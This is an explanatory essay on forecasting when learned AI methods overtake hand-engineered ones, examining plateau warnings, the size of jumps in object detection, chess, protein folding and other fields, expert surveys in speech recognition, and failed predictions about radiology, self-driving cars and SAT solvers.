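The rule can be tested on the crossovers by adding three years to the date of each data set. For image classification it gives 2013, a year late. For weather, counting from the shared WeatherBench data of 2020, it gives 2023, which is also close. For telephone speech, where researchers were already using the Switchboard recordings in 1995, it gives 1998, 13 years early. For translation between English and French, it gives 1996. The rule gives no date for AlphaZero, which needed no data set.

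## Whether a plateau in the old method warns of a switch

Prices and data sets affect what a learned method can do. A forecaster could instead watch the hand-engineered method, on the theory that a learned one overtakes it once it stops improving. Object detection seems to fit this theory. The best scores rose slowly from 2010 to 2012, and in 2013 a neural network easily beat them.

Testing whether a plateau warns of a switch requires a fixed rule, because most long records contain a slow stretch somewhere before the switch. The rule could raise an alarm when the old method's best score has improved at less than half its earlier average rate for two years. An alarm is a hit if a learned method overtakes the old one within the next three years, and a false alarm otherwise. A switch with no alarm in the preceding three years is a miss.

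These numbers are arbitrary, and the length of the window matters most. A ten-year window would turn some false alarms into hits, but "some time in the next ten years" is an imprecise forecast.

### Why a slowdown might come first

The usual theory comes from Richard Foster, a management consultant, in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort put into it and described the result as an S-curve. Progress is slow while engineers learn the basics, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears a limit. A rival technology with a higher limit performs worse at first but eventually overtakes it.

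A simple S-curve for performance $P$ after effort $x$ is

$$P = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_0)}},$$

where $L$ is the limit, $k$ sets how steep the curve is, and $x_0$ is its midpoint. The gain from a little more effort is $kP(1 - P/L)$, which is greatest when $P$ is half of $L$. It falls to half that maximum when the technology reaches about 85% of its limit. A lasting slowdown would therefore be a reasonable sign that little improvement remained, if progress followed this curve and effort stayed constant.

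Effort often changes, though, and a chart of yearly scores can flatten because fewer people are working on the problem. Pieraccini said that funding for speech recognition moved to security work after 2001, which would have slowed progress even if the method was far from its limit. The theory also assumes that a better rival exists, but a technology can reach its limit years before anyone has a replacement.

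### Disk drives, lamps and chip-making equipment

Clayton Christensen tested the theory on disk drives in 1992, in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*. Manufacturers disagreed about when the older ferrite recording heads had reached their limit. Some switched to newer thin-film heads when progress seemed to be ending, while others kept refining ferrite heads and stored data much more densely than the first group had thought possible. Christensen suggested that forecasting the end of a technology's progress could cause that progress to stop, because engineers who believe the forecast stop working on the technology. A plateau could then follow the decision to switch instead of causing it.

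In 2005 the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis compared 14 technologies in four markets and found few smooth S-curves. Most technologies went long periods without improving, then improved in large jumps. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then regained the lead after almost 20 years. A forecaster who took the stagnation as a warning would have been right about the first switch, but that switch was not permanent. *Demystifying Disruption*, their 2011 study of 36 technologies in seven markets, also found that rivals overtook each other repeatedly, and that many coexisted without one displacing the other.

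Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. If progress does come in steps, a flat stretch may just be the normal wait between them. Suppose a technology has a 25% chance of improving each year, independent of other years. The chance of seeing no improvement is then 56% over any two years and 24% over any five. The alarm rule would therefore often go off while the technology was still improving at its usual rate.

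An old technology can also improve because the products around it improve. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) studied ten changes of technology in the equipment that prints circuits on computer chips. They explain the speed of each change by how much the new technology still needs from other products and how far improvements in other products can help the old one. In *Right Tech, Wrong Time*, Kapoor and Adner (2016) give the example of electric cars, which need a network of charging stations, and add that improving what surrounds an old technology can prolong its life.

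This explains why an old method can stop improving years before it is replaced. If the new one still lacks something essential, the switch has to wait for it and may then be quick. Image classification fits this fairly well, since neural networks needed graphics processors and a large set of labelled photographs. A forecaster would have learned more about the date by following those two than the old method's scores.

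### Object detection on PASCAL VOC

In the PASCAL VOC challenge, a detector had to draw a box around every object of 20 kinds, such as bicycles, cats and sofas, and give each box a confidence. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object closely enough and no earlier box has already found that object. *Average precision* measures how well the detector ranks its correct boxes ahead of its wrong ones. Suppose the photographs contain three cats, and the three boxes with the highest confidence are right, wrong and right, in that order. When the detector finds the first cat, all its boxes so far are correct. When it finds the second, two out of three are. It never finds the third, so its average precision is $(1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + 0)/3$, or 56%. The contest score is the mean over the 20 classes.

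The yearly best scores in the table come from a chart in Shapiro's lecture slides *Recognition IV*, most of which Ross Girshick made. The numbers of labelled training photographs come from *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the challenge.

| Year | Best score | Gain in points | Photographs for training |
|---|---|---|---|
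| 2007 | 17% | – | – |
| 2008 | 23% | 6 | 4,332 |
| 2009 | 28% | 5 | 7,054 |
| 2010 | 37% | 9 | 10,103 |
| 2011 | 41% | 4 | 11,540 |
| 2012 | 41% | 0 | 11,540 |

The best score rose by 6.7 points a year from 2007 to 2010 and by 2 points a year from 2010 to 2012. The later rate is less than half the earlier one, so the rule gives an alarm in 2012, although the score was completely flat in only one year.

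The random choice of test photographs can't explain the slowdown. When Everingham and colleagues resampled the 2012 test, the scores for single classes such as bicycles and horses had a 95% range of about 3 points either way. If the errors in different classes are independent, the range for the average of 20 classes is about 0.7 points either way.

A lack of new training data may explain some of it, since the flat year was the only one after 2008 in which the organisers added no photographs to the collection. But later results confirm that progress had slowed. SegDPM, the leading system when the neural network arrived in 2013, scored 40.4% on the 2010 test, only about 3 points more than the 2010 winner. It combined several hand-designed techniques, and Girshick's slides label this period "increasing complexity & plateau".

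The neural network was R-CNN. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) begin *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* by saying that detection performance "has plateaued in the last few years". The quotation comes from the paper's fifth version, which cites results from the 2014 ImageNet contest. R-CNN had already ended the plateau by then, so the remark was made in hindsight and was not a warning.

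R-CNN first used an existing method to propose about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object. It stretched or squeezed each region to a fixed size and passed it through a copy of AlexNet, which reduced the region to 4,096 numbers. A simple classifier for each kind of object then scored those numbers. On the 2012 test R-CNN reached 53.3%, while the best contest entry, from the University of Amsterdam, reached 40.9%. The 2010 test allows a closer comparison, because an older Amsterdam system used the same method of proposing regions but described them with hand-designed features. That system scored 35.1%, and R-CNN scored 53.7%.

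The PASCAL collection was too small to train a network of this size from scratch, so Girshick and his colleagues trained it on ImageNet first and then adjusted it on the PASCAL photographs. The adjustment added 8 points on the 2007 test. Even without it, the network scored 46.2%, against 33.7% for the deformable part model, a popular hand-designed detector that matches templates for an object and its movable parts. Because R-CNN depended on AlexNet and the ImageNet photographs, it could hardly have appeared before them, however long the old detectors had gone without improving.

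Researchers at the October 2012 ImageNet workshop argued about whether AlexNet's success would carry over to PASCAL detection. Someone following the argument could have guessed that a switch would come in a year or two, and the switch took about 13 months. The plateau made that guess slightly safer but had little to do with the date. Success was not certain either. Another neural detector of the time, which predicted box positions directly, scored 30.5% on the 2007 test, less than the deformable part model.

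### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

The table applies the rule to the other fields. Image classification is missing because the ImageNet contest had only two yearly results before the switch, too few to show a slowdown.

| Field | The incumbent's progress | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Slow from 2010 to 2012 | Hit: switch in 2013 |
| Go | No fall in the handicap from March 2012 to March 2014 | Hit: switch by October 2015 |
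| English-to-German translation | Phrase-based systems slow from 2013 to 2015 | Hit: switch in 2015–16 |
| Telephone speech | Slow from 2000 to 2002 | False alarm: rapid progress until 2004 |
| Go | Apparently slow from about 2000 to 2006 | False alarm: a new hand-designed search |
| Telephone speech | No official tests after 2004 | Miss: switch in 2011 |
| Chess engines | Steady until 2020 | Miss: switch in 2020 |
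| Weather | Steady gain of a day per decade | Miss: switch in 2022 |

That makes three hits, three misses and two false alarms. The early Go result is the least certain, because there was no yearly rating for those years. The speech miss is partly due to missing tests, without which nobody could have seen a slowdown.

In translation, whether a plateau preceded the switch depends on what counts as the old method. Phrase-based systems gained only a quarter of a point a year on Edinburgh's fixed test from 2013 to 2015, compared with a long-run rate of about 1.3 points a year for the field, which is slow enough to count as a warning. But if the old method is the best older system of any kind, including Edinburgh's syntax-based one, it gained 0.85 points a year, and there would have been no warning.

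The plateaus that proved to be false alarms ended in two ways. In speech, the old method itself recovered. In Go, the next advance came from another hand-designed method, Monte Carlo tree search. Translation also advanced briefly through another hand-designed method.

Three of the five alarms came before a switch, but that proportion is probably too high. The sample includes only fields where learned methods eventually won, so it leaves out fields where an engineered method stalled and nothing replaced it. The long flat stretches that Sood and Tellis found suggest there are many such fields.

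### How far a plateau should move a forecast

A plateau should raise the estimated chance of a switch somewhat, by an amount that depends on how common plateaus are at other times. Suppose a forecaster gives a switch a 10% chance in the next three years. In the count above, alarms preceded half of the crossovers. If a quarter of ordinary periods also produce an alarm, the chance after an alarm is

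$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.25} \approx 18\%.$$

If only 10% of ordinary periods produce a plateau, the chance that a plateau signals a switch is 36%. If 56% do, as in the example of random jumps, the chance is 9%, and a plateau is useless as a warning. Nobody has measured this proportion for engineered software. Steady progress is little reassurance either, because chess engines and weather models were improving normally when learned methods overtook them.

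A plateau is much less useful for forecasting the date. The switch came about a year after the alarm in object detection and a year and a half after it in Go, but nine years after the 2002 alarm in speech. In the crossing-date formula, a plateau only sets the incumbent's rate of improvement to about zero, which makes little difference when the challenger is improving quickly. In English-to-German translation, for example, the crossing would have come only about a month later if the best older system had kept gaining 0.85 points a year.

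When the learned method is improving slowly, a forecast that accounts for a plateau in the old method can still be wrong. In the speech hindcast from 2008, assuming that the old method had stopped improving changed the forecast from no crossover to a crossover 22 years too late. The error came from the networks' rate of improvement, which nobody could have learned from the old method's scores.

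## How many years of earlier progress each jump was worth

The same gain looks more impressive after a plateau than after years of fast progress. To compare jumps in different fields, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts each one into *years of earlier progress*. Suppose a new result beats the previous best by $\Delta$, the best had been improving by $v$ a year, and $t$ years have passed since the previous best. The jump is then worth

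$$Y = \frac{\Delta}{v} - t$$

years. In AI Impacts' example, a record had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new result takes it to 800. Those 200 units equal 100 years of progress, five of which have passed, so the result is 95 years ahead of the trend.

The formula subtracts the time that passed, so if a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once, its jump counts as zero years. AlphaGo's lead of four or five stones also counts for less, because the older Go programs had barely improved for several years.

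The result depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress, $v$, which the researcher must choose. AI Impacts normally assumes that progress followed a straight line or grew by a steady percentage, and uses the average rate between two past results. It reports only jumps worth at least ten years. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that the new result clearly departs from an established trend, which is hard to show when the record is short or noisy.

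### AlexNet on three scales

The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% to 25.8%, and then to 16.4% with AlexNet. The table shows the size of AlexNet's jump on the three scales that AI Impacts used.

| Scale | Gain, 2010–11 | Gain, 2011–12 | Years of progress | After subtracting one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
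| Reciprocal | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These round to the published figures of 3, 4 and 6 years. AI Impacts finds the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate more plausible than the raw rate, because cutting errors from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%.

AlexNet's jump is well short of ten years on all three scales, but the earlier trend rests on only two contests, the fewest the method allows. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The slope is also doubtful, because so many of the categories changed between the two contests. If the new categories were easier and accounted for one point of the 2.4-point improvement, the jump on the raw scale grows from 2.9 years to 5.7. If they accounted for two-thirds of the improvement, it passes ten years. If the new categories were instead harder and reduced the measured improvement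 by one point, the jump shrinks to 1.8 years.

### New computers and a new engine in 2008

A change in the test can also look like a jump in the technology. AI Impacts found that the best chess program on the Swedish rating list improved very regularly from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth four years of earlier progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates what seems to be the same jump to 2007 and puts it at "a bit over five years". This figure is probably larger because it doesn't subtract the year that passed during the jump.

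According to Grace, the Swedish association moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. A new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead on the list at about the same time. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also rose sharply around then, so the new computers can't explain the whole jump.

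At the earlier rate of 50 points a year, a jump of a bit over five years is roughly 250 points. Subtracting the 120 points that came from hardware leaves 130, or 2.6 years of progress, and only 1.6 after subtracting the year that passed. But faster computers had probably supplied about half of the earlier rate too, leaving 25 points a year from software. At that rate, 130 points are worth 5.2 years, or 4.2 after subtracting the year that passed. Removing hardware from both the jump and the trend therefore gives nearly the same figure as leaving it in both.

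Deep Rybka 3 had a hand-written evaluation, so its 2008 jump came within the existing method. The jump from the switch to a learned evaluation in 2020 was no larger. Stockfish 12 gained 90 to 168 points, which equalled between 1.5 and 3.6 years of progress at the rates of the three previous years. Someone trying to find the change of method by looking for the largest jump in chess ratings could easily have picked 2008.

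### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested how well researchers can predict that shape from the protein's amino acid sequence. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers. The hardest category, *free modelling*, covers proteins whose shapes are new.

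The usual score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. If $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within $d$ ångströms of their true position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the score is

$$\mathrm{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

A prediction that places 40% of a protein's residues within 1 ångström of their experimentally measured positions, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 70. According to *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), by the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, random predictions score about 20, those with the right overall shape about 50 and accurate ones about 70. Scores above 90 require even the small details to be right.

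Established programs such as Rosetta searched for the shape with the lowest energy, using formulas meant to work for any protein. In the 2010s researchers added evidence from evolution. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so comparing thousands of related proteins shows which pairs are probably close together. AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in 2018, used a deep neural network to turn this evidence into probabilities for the distance between each pair, then adjusted the shape until the distances fitted.

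AlphaFold came first in free modelling at CASP13 in 2018. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019) reports that the best group in 2016 had not made extensive use of deep learning. The crossover in free modelling therefore came in 2018. On proteins that resembled known ones, AlphaFold lost to a group led by Yang Zhang.

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times normal progress between contests, which he took to be the average gain from 2012 to 2016. He wrote that the gain in 2016 had been about as large in absolute terms, although it "generated few if any headlines". If the 2016 gain was also 1.8 times the average, the 2014 gain was only about 0.2 times the average, because the average is calculated from those two gains.

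In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a redesigned version, reached a median score of 92.4. AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast provides a way to estimate its gain in the same units. He thought two more contests at the field's new, faster pace might bring the average to about 85. If AlphaFold's average in 2018 was about 60, that pace was 12.5 points per contest, and AlphaFold 2 gained 32.4 points, as much as 2.6 contests at that pace. The faster pace was between 1.3 and 1.8 units per contest, depending on whether he averaged the gains since 2012 or used only the latest one, so AlphaFold 2 gained about 3.3 to 4.7 units. Allowing for a 2018 average between 50 and 70 widens the range to between 3.1 and 5.4 units.

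| Contest | Progress of the best free-modelling entry | Gain in normal contests |
|---|---|---|
| About 2002 to 2012 | Almost flat | About 0 |
| 2014 | First small gains from evolutionary evidence | 0.2 |
| 2016 | Large gains from evolutionary evidence | 1.8 |
| 2018 | AlphaFold | 1.8 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 3 to 5 |

The last figure is probably too high, because 92.4 is the median for all the proteins in the contest, while the forecast of 85 was an average for the hardest ones.

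The contests are two years apart, so AlphaFold's 1.8 units equal 3.6 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the two years that passed puts it 1.6 years ahead of the trend. The same calculation gives about 5 to 7 years for AlphaFold 2. AlQuraishi's personal expectation was off by a similar amount, eight years. In 2018 he thought it would take another ten years for most predictions to score above 90, and it took two.

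He objected to calling AlphaFold 2 the "ImageNet moment" for proteins because he considered AlexNet's advance incremental by comparison. Measured in years of earlier progress, though, AlexNet's jump of 3 to 6 years is not much smaller than AlphaFold 2's. This doesn't measure usefulness, and for many biologists a prediction with the details right is far more useful than one with only the overall shape. AlphaFold 2's jump also came after the crossover, so it was a gain by one learned method over another.

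All these figures use the rate from 2012 to 2016, when progress was unusually fast. If the trend starts in 2002, the field had gained 2 units in 14 years, and AlphaFold's jump in 2018 is worth 10.6 years instead of 1.6. The 2016 gain made few headlines but was the contest's largest by this measure. Its value varies even more, from 16 years if the trend starts in 2012 to more than a century if it starts in 2002, because there had been almost no earlier progress to compare it with.

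### The other switches

The table gives the formula's results for six switches, using the trends from earlier sections. Where two trends were reasonable, it gives both results.

| Switch | Gain | Earlier progress per year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone speech, 2011 | A third fewer errors | 10% fewer errors | 3.7 |
| Image classification, 2012 | 9.4 points | 2.4 points | 2.9 |
| Object detection, 2013 | 12.4 points | 2.0 or 4.8 points | 5.1 or 1.5 |
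| English-to-German translation, 2016 | 2.7 points | 0.85 or 1.3 points | 2.2 or 1.1 |
| Protein structure, 2018 | 1.8 units | 0.5 or 0.14 units | 1.6 or 10.6 |
| Chess engines, 2020 | 90 to 168 points | 33 to 41 points | 1.5 to 3.6 |

Most of the jumps were worth between one and six years of earlier progress. The speech figure is for the like-for-like comparison; the deep network had not yet beaten the best complete system of 2004. The translation figure counts Edinburgh's syntax-based system among the older methods. Measured against phrase-based systems alone, which had nearly stopped improving, the neural system's jump was worth almost 15 years.

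The date of a switch could be hard to forecast even when the jump was small. The jump in speech was worth less than four years of earlier progress, but the hindcasts from 2008 gave either 2033 or no crossover at all. The formula compares the winning result with the trend in the best scores, so it leaves out the challenger's earlier progress, which forecasters most needed to know.

### Jumps in other technologies

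The jumps in the table are small by the standards of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). AI Impacts searched 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend, and 53 smaller or less robust ones. Nuclear weapons, for example, were worth about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. Image classification and chess were the only AI trends in the search, and neither had a jump of ten years.

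The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their totals overstate how common jumps are. Even so, a typical trend had only about one clear jump worth a century or more of earlier progress per thousand years of records. Jumps worth at least ten years averaged 4.6 per trend for single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, but only 0.3 per trend for measures of how well a product did its job. Benchmark scores for speech or translation fit better in the second group, though it contained only six trends.

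The assumed shape of the trend can matter far more than it did for AlexNet. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing by a steady percentage. But growth in the size of the warships used for comparison had been accelerating, and on a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

One of the ten large jumps resembles a switch to a learned method. In 1919 a converted bomber made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, averaging 106 knots, 351 years ahead of the trend set by ships. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not enter this record until they could carry enough fuel for the crossing. Someone could have foreseen the jump by following the range of aeroplanes, but not from the record alone. Deep networks likewise had no scores in the ImageNet contest until the year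 they won it, although their results on smaller pictures had been improving.

### Allowing for jumps in a forecast

The formula can measure a jump only after it has happened, but a record of past jumps could help a forecaster set an error range. Suppose two trend lines will meet in ten years. If the challenger then makes a jump that closes as much of the gap as four years of steady progress would, they will meet in six. The Swedish chess list had one jump of about that size in 34 years, which suggests a chance of roughly 3% a year. At that rate, there is a 16% chance of a jump in the first six years, which would bring the crossing forward by the full four years, and a further 10% chance of one in the last four, which would close the remaining gap at once. Together, these give about a one in four chance that the crossing comes early.

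If such jumps happen in 10% of years, the chance rises to 65%. No one has measured how often AI benchmarks jump, and a list of successful switches can't show this. The adjustment is also unnecessary where a field has a long record of its own. Farmer and Lafond based the error ranges they tested for technology costs on real forecasting errors, so the ranges already reflected any jumps in those costs. A borrowed record is most useful for a case like ImageNet, where two results were too few to show how large a surprise to expect.

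The extra uncertainty applies to both sides of the forecast. The jump on the chess list came from a hand-written engine, and a jump like that delays the date when learned methods take the lead. A jump can also be the start of faster progress. Before 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct had risen by 0.41 degrees a year. That year a new material put the record 140 years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts estimates that the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. After AlphaFold's first win, AlQuraishi warned against expecting another gain of that kind, since "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once", but the next contest brought a larger gain.

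## Predictions of a switch that came too early

In nearly all the fields covered so far, a learned method eventually overtook the hand-engineered ones, so anyone who predicted this was eventually right. That is partly because of how people choose their examples. If researchers in twenty fields predict a switch within ten years and it happens in six, a history of those six will contain only correct predictions. Correcting for this requires predictions recorded before the outcomes were known, including the ones that failed.

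### Five surveys of speech researchers

The best record of this kind comes from speech recognition. In 1997 Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield gave attendees at a leading speech workshop twelve statements about the future and asked them to write the year in which each would become true, or an X for "never". According to *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005), 45% of the 180 attendees returned the form. Moore repeated the survey in 2003 and 2009, and with Ricard Marxer in 2015 and 2021, adding new statements along the way. The group of respondents changed between surveys, and their number ranged from 127 in 2009 to 21 in 2021.

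The table gives the median answers to some of the statements, taken from *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023). An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it.

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs come with dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 |
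| People normally book flights by talking to a machine on the phone | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2030 |
| Television captions are automatic everywhere | 2010 | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Recognisers are as accurate as the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned hidden Markov models | – | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned n-gram models | – | 2100 | 2045 | 2030 |
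| All twelve original statements | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 |

Between the 1997 and 2009 surveys, the overall median predicted date moved 18 years later, so the predicted events seemed further away in 2009 than they had in 1997. The share of "never" answers rose from 17% to 28%. Moore (2011) concluded in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* that the future seemed "generally no nearer" than before. The 2009 survey found no correlation between respondents' optimism and their years in the field. One respondent in 1997 had answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

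Nine of the twelve median dates from 1997 fell in 2020 or earlier. According to the 2021 medians, only two of those nine events had happened by 2021. Moore and Marxer treat voice recognition at home as already a reality, which would make three. If the 2021 medians are right, the nine forecasts were about 16 years too early on average. That figure is rough because seven of the nine new dates were still in the future in 2021.

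Workshop participants nevertheless found the 1997 results so negative that the organisers, fearing the effect on funding agencies, agreed not to publish them, and they did not appear until 2005. If researchers in other fields have also withheld negative results, published forecasts will tend to be more optimistic than what researchers privately believe.

### Early about products, late about methods

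Many of the statements depended on what people would choose to use. At the 1997 meeting, many attendees firmly believed that most PCs would soon have dictation, but they were much less sure how many people would use it. The share who thought that automatic flight booking by phone would never become normal rose from 5% in 1997 to 41% in 2015. Respondents pointed out that booking on a website was easier (Moore and Marxer, 2016, *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*). Nobody could have predicted that from recognisers' error rates, even with a perfect forecast of them.

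The 1997 respondents' median prediction of 2020 for human-level accuracy was nearly right, at least on benchmarks. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, reports that recognisers had passed professional transcribers on two of the most studied ones. The 2021 respondents still put human-level accuracy nine years away, presumably because they had in mind ordinary speech in noisy rooms rather than benchmark recordings. By the benchmark standard, the 2009 respondents' prediction was about 15 years too late, even though they answered only two years before deep networks beat older methods on telephone speech.

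The statement about hidden Markov models is the closest to a question about a change of method. In 2003, 41% of respondents said that most recognisers would never abandon these models, and the median answer was 2040. By 2021 nobody said never and the median was 2025, so the 2040 forecast was probably about 15 years too late. The forecast for n-gram models was even worse. The same researchers therefore predicted products too early but changes of method too late. Their error about hidden Markov models doesn't translate directly into an error about the crossover, though, because the winning networks of 2011 still worked inside such a model.

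All these dates rested on judgement. Respondents were asked only for a year, not a calculation, and their answers clustered on round numbers and, in the first two surveys, about ten years ahead. The researchers also changed their minds about hidden Markov models mainly after the networks had overtaken them. The share answering "never" fell from 29% in 2009 to 9% in 2015.

### Hinton and the radiologists

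In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped create AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would interpret medical scans better than they did within five years, or ten at most. In *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*, Smith (2025) recalls that Hinton compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that nobody on stage objected, though the other speakers included the leading researchers Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio.

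Gans separates Hinton's prediction that programs would read scans better than radiologists from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice could be wrong even if the prediction was right, because hospitals might still need radiologists, either for the rest of their work or because cheaper reading led doctors to order more scans.

He was wrong about the job, as machines do not appear to be replacing radiologists. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a US government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. It also reports that more radiology jobs were advertised in 2025 than five years earlier, which radiologists attribute to an ageing population and growing demand for scans. The average US radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

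The forecast about images is harder to score. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a tool at the Mayo Clinic that saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney examination. That is a large saving, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and kidneys are a small part of radiology. A program might beat radiologists on one condition years before it could match them on everything they look for, so there could be dozens of dates on which programs became "better than a radiologist".

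Hinton has admitted part of the error. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in May 2025 he said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he now thinks AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". By his own account, the five-year date was too early even for image analysis. The ten-year limit ends in 2026.

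Hinton had a performance trend to support his prediction, but it came from a different task. Neural networks had passed a trained person's accuracy on ImageNet the year before, and he assumed that the same progress would carry over to medical scans. A similar extrapolation in speech recognition, from voice search to telephone calls, would have been correct. But speech researchers could check it within months on an existing test, and radiology had no single test of that kind.

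### Self-driving cars

Carmakers made more specific promises than Hinton did, and about something the public could easily check.

| Company | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels or pedals in 2021 | Shut down its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such trip by that date |
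| General Motors, November 2017 | A robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | Missed the date, and stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | A small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat |

Driverless taxis arrived at about the time Ford had named, but another company ran them. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, started offering the public rides without safety drivers in Phoenix in October 2020 and now operates in several US cities. A 2016 forecast that some company would carry paying passengers without a driver by 2021 would have been right. The promises failed because each company was predicting its own success, often on a very large scale.

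Most of these predictions failed because the cars could not yet drive safely enough without supervision, not because adoption was slow. Passengers were willing to ride. The promises also weren't based on a reliable trend. California published yearly counts of how often test drivers had to take over, but each company chose its own roads and had some freedom in deciding which takeovers to report. Promising an early date also helped a company attract investors, so these forecasts deserve less trust than answers to an anonymous survey.

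Today's self-driving cars are still partly hand-engineered, although a neural network, ALVINN, was already steering a van in 1989. Waymo combines learned models with detailed maps, laser sensors and engineered safety checks. Tesla went further in 2024 and replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a neural network that turns camera images into driving decisions. But Waymo, whose system is less fully learned, was carrying passengers without a driver years before Tesla was. The carmakers had promised that machines would replace human drivers, not that learned software would overtake engineered software.

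### Solvers that have to be right

Engineered methods may still be ahead in some fields, such as *Boolean satisfiability*, or SAT, in which a program decides whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, no choice works for "(A or B) and (not A or B) and (not B)", because the last part requires B to be false, the first then requires A to be true, and the second requires A to be false. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuit designs and software, where a formula can have millions of variables.

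Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value, works out what follows, and, whenever it reaches a contradiction, adds a rule that excludes the combination of values that caused it. Despite the name, this isn't machine learning, because the solver deduces each rule from the formula it is solving and normally starts afresh on the next formula.

Researchers have held competitions for SAT solvers since the 1990s. Biere (2023) reran 25 past winners, the oldest from 1992, on the same hardware, so the progress of hand-written solvers is unusually well documented. In the main competition, a solver has 5,000 seconds for each formula and must supply either values that satisfy it or a proof that none exist. Its score is its average time, with each unsolved formula counted as 10,000 seconds. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024) reports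 that Kissat, a hand-written solver from Freiburg, came first in all three main categories that year.

The apparent crossover in 2025 was limited to formulas that had a solution. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists AE-Kissat-MAB as the winner, with 327 of 400 formulas solved, and a standard version of Kissat as the runner-up, with 321. The winner's developers had started from Kissat and used a language model to improve its code. AE-Kissat-MAB solved 173 formulas that had a solution, compared with Kissat's 163, but 154 that had none, compared with Kissat's 158.

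Satsuma-iter+kissat won overall in 2026, solving 276 formulas, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the SAtRes research group's report from the conference. Satsuma looks for symmetries so that the solver doesn't have to search equivalent possibilities twice. But the competition had changed its rules to put solvers written or tuned by AI in separate categories and bar them from the regular prizes, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. A forecaster who watched only the regular prizes would no longer see a crossover if one happened.

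A switch may already be under way. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had a coding agent write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37. They gave the agent 80% of the formulas in each family and tested its solver on the rest. They compared that solver with whichever of the last four overall winners had done best on the 80%. The new solvers were better on 64% of families and about five times better on average, including the time to check the answers. One solver detected that its formulas described rooks on a chessboard and proved them impossible by counting rows.

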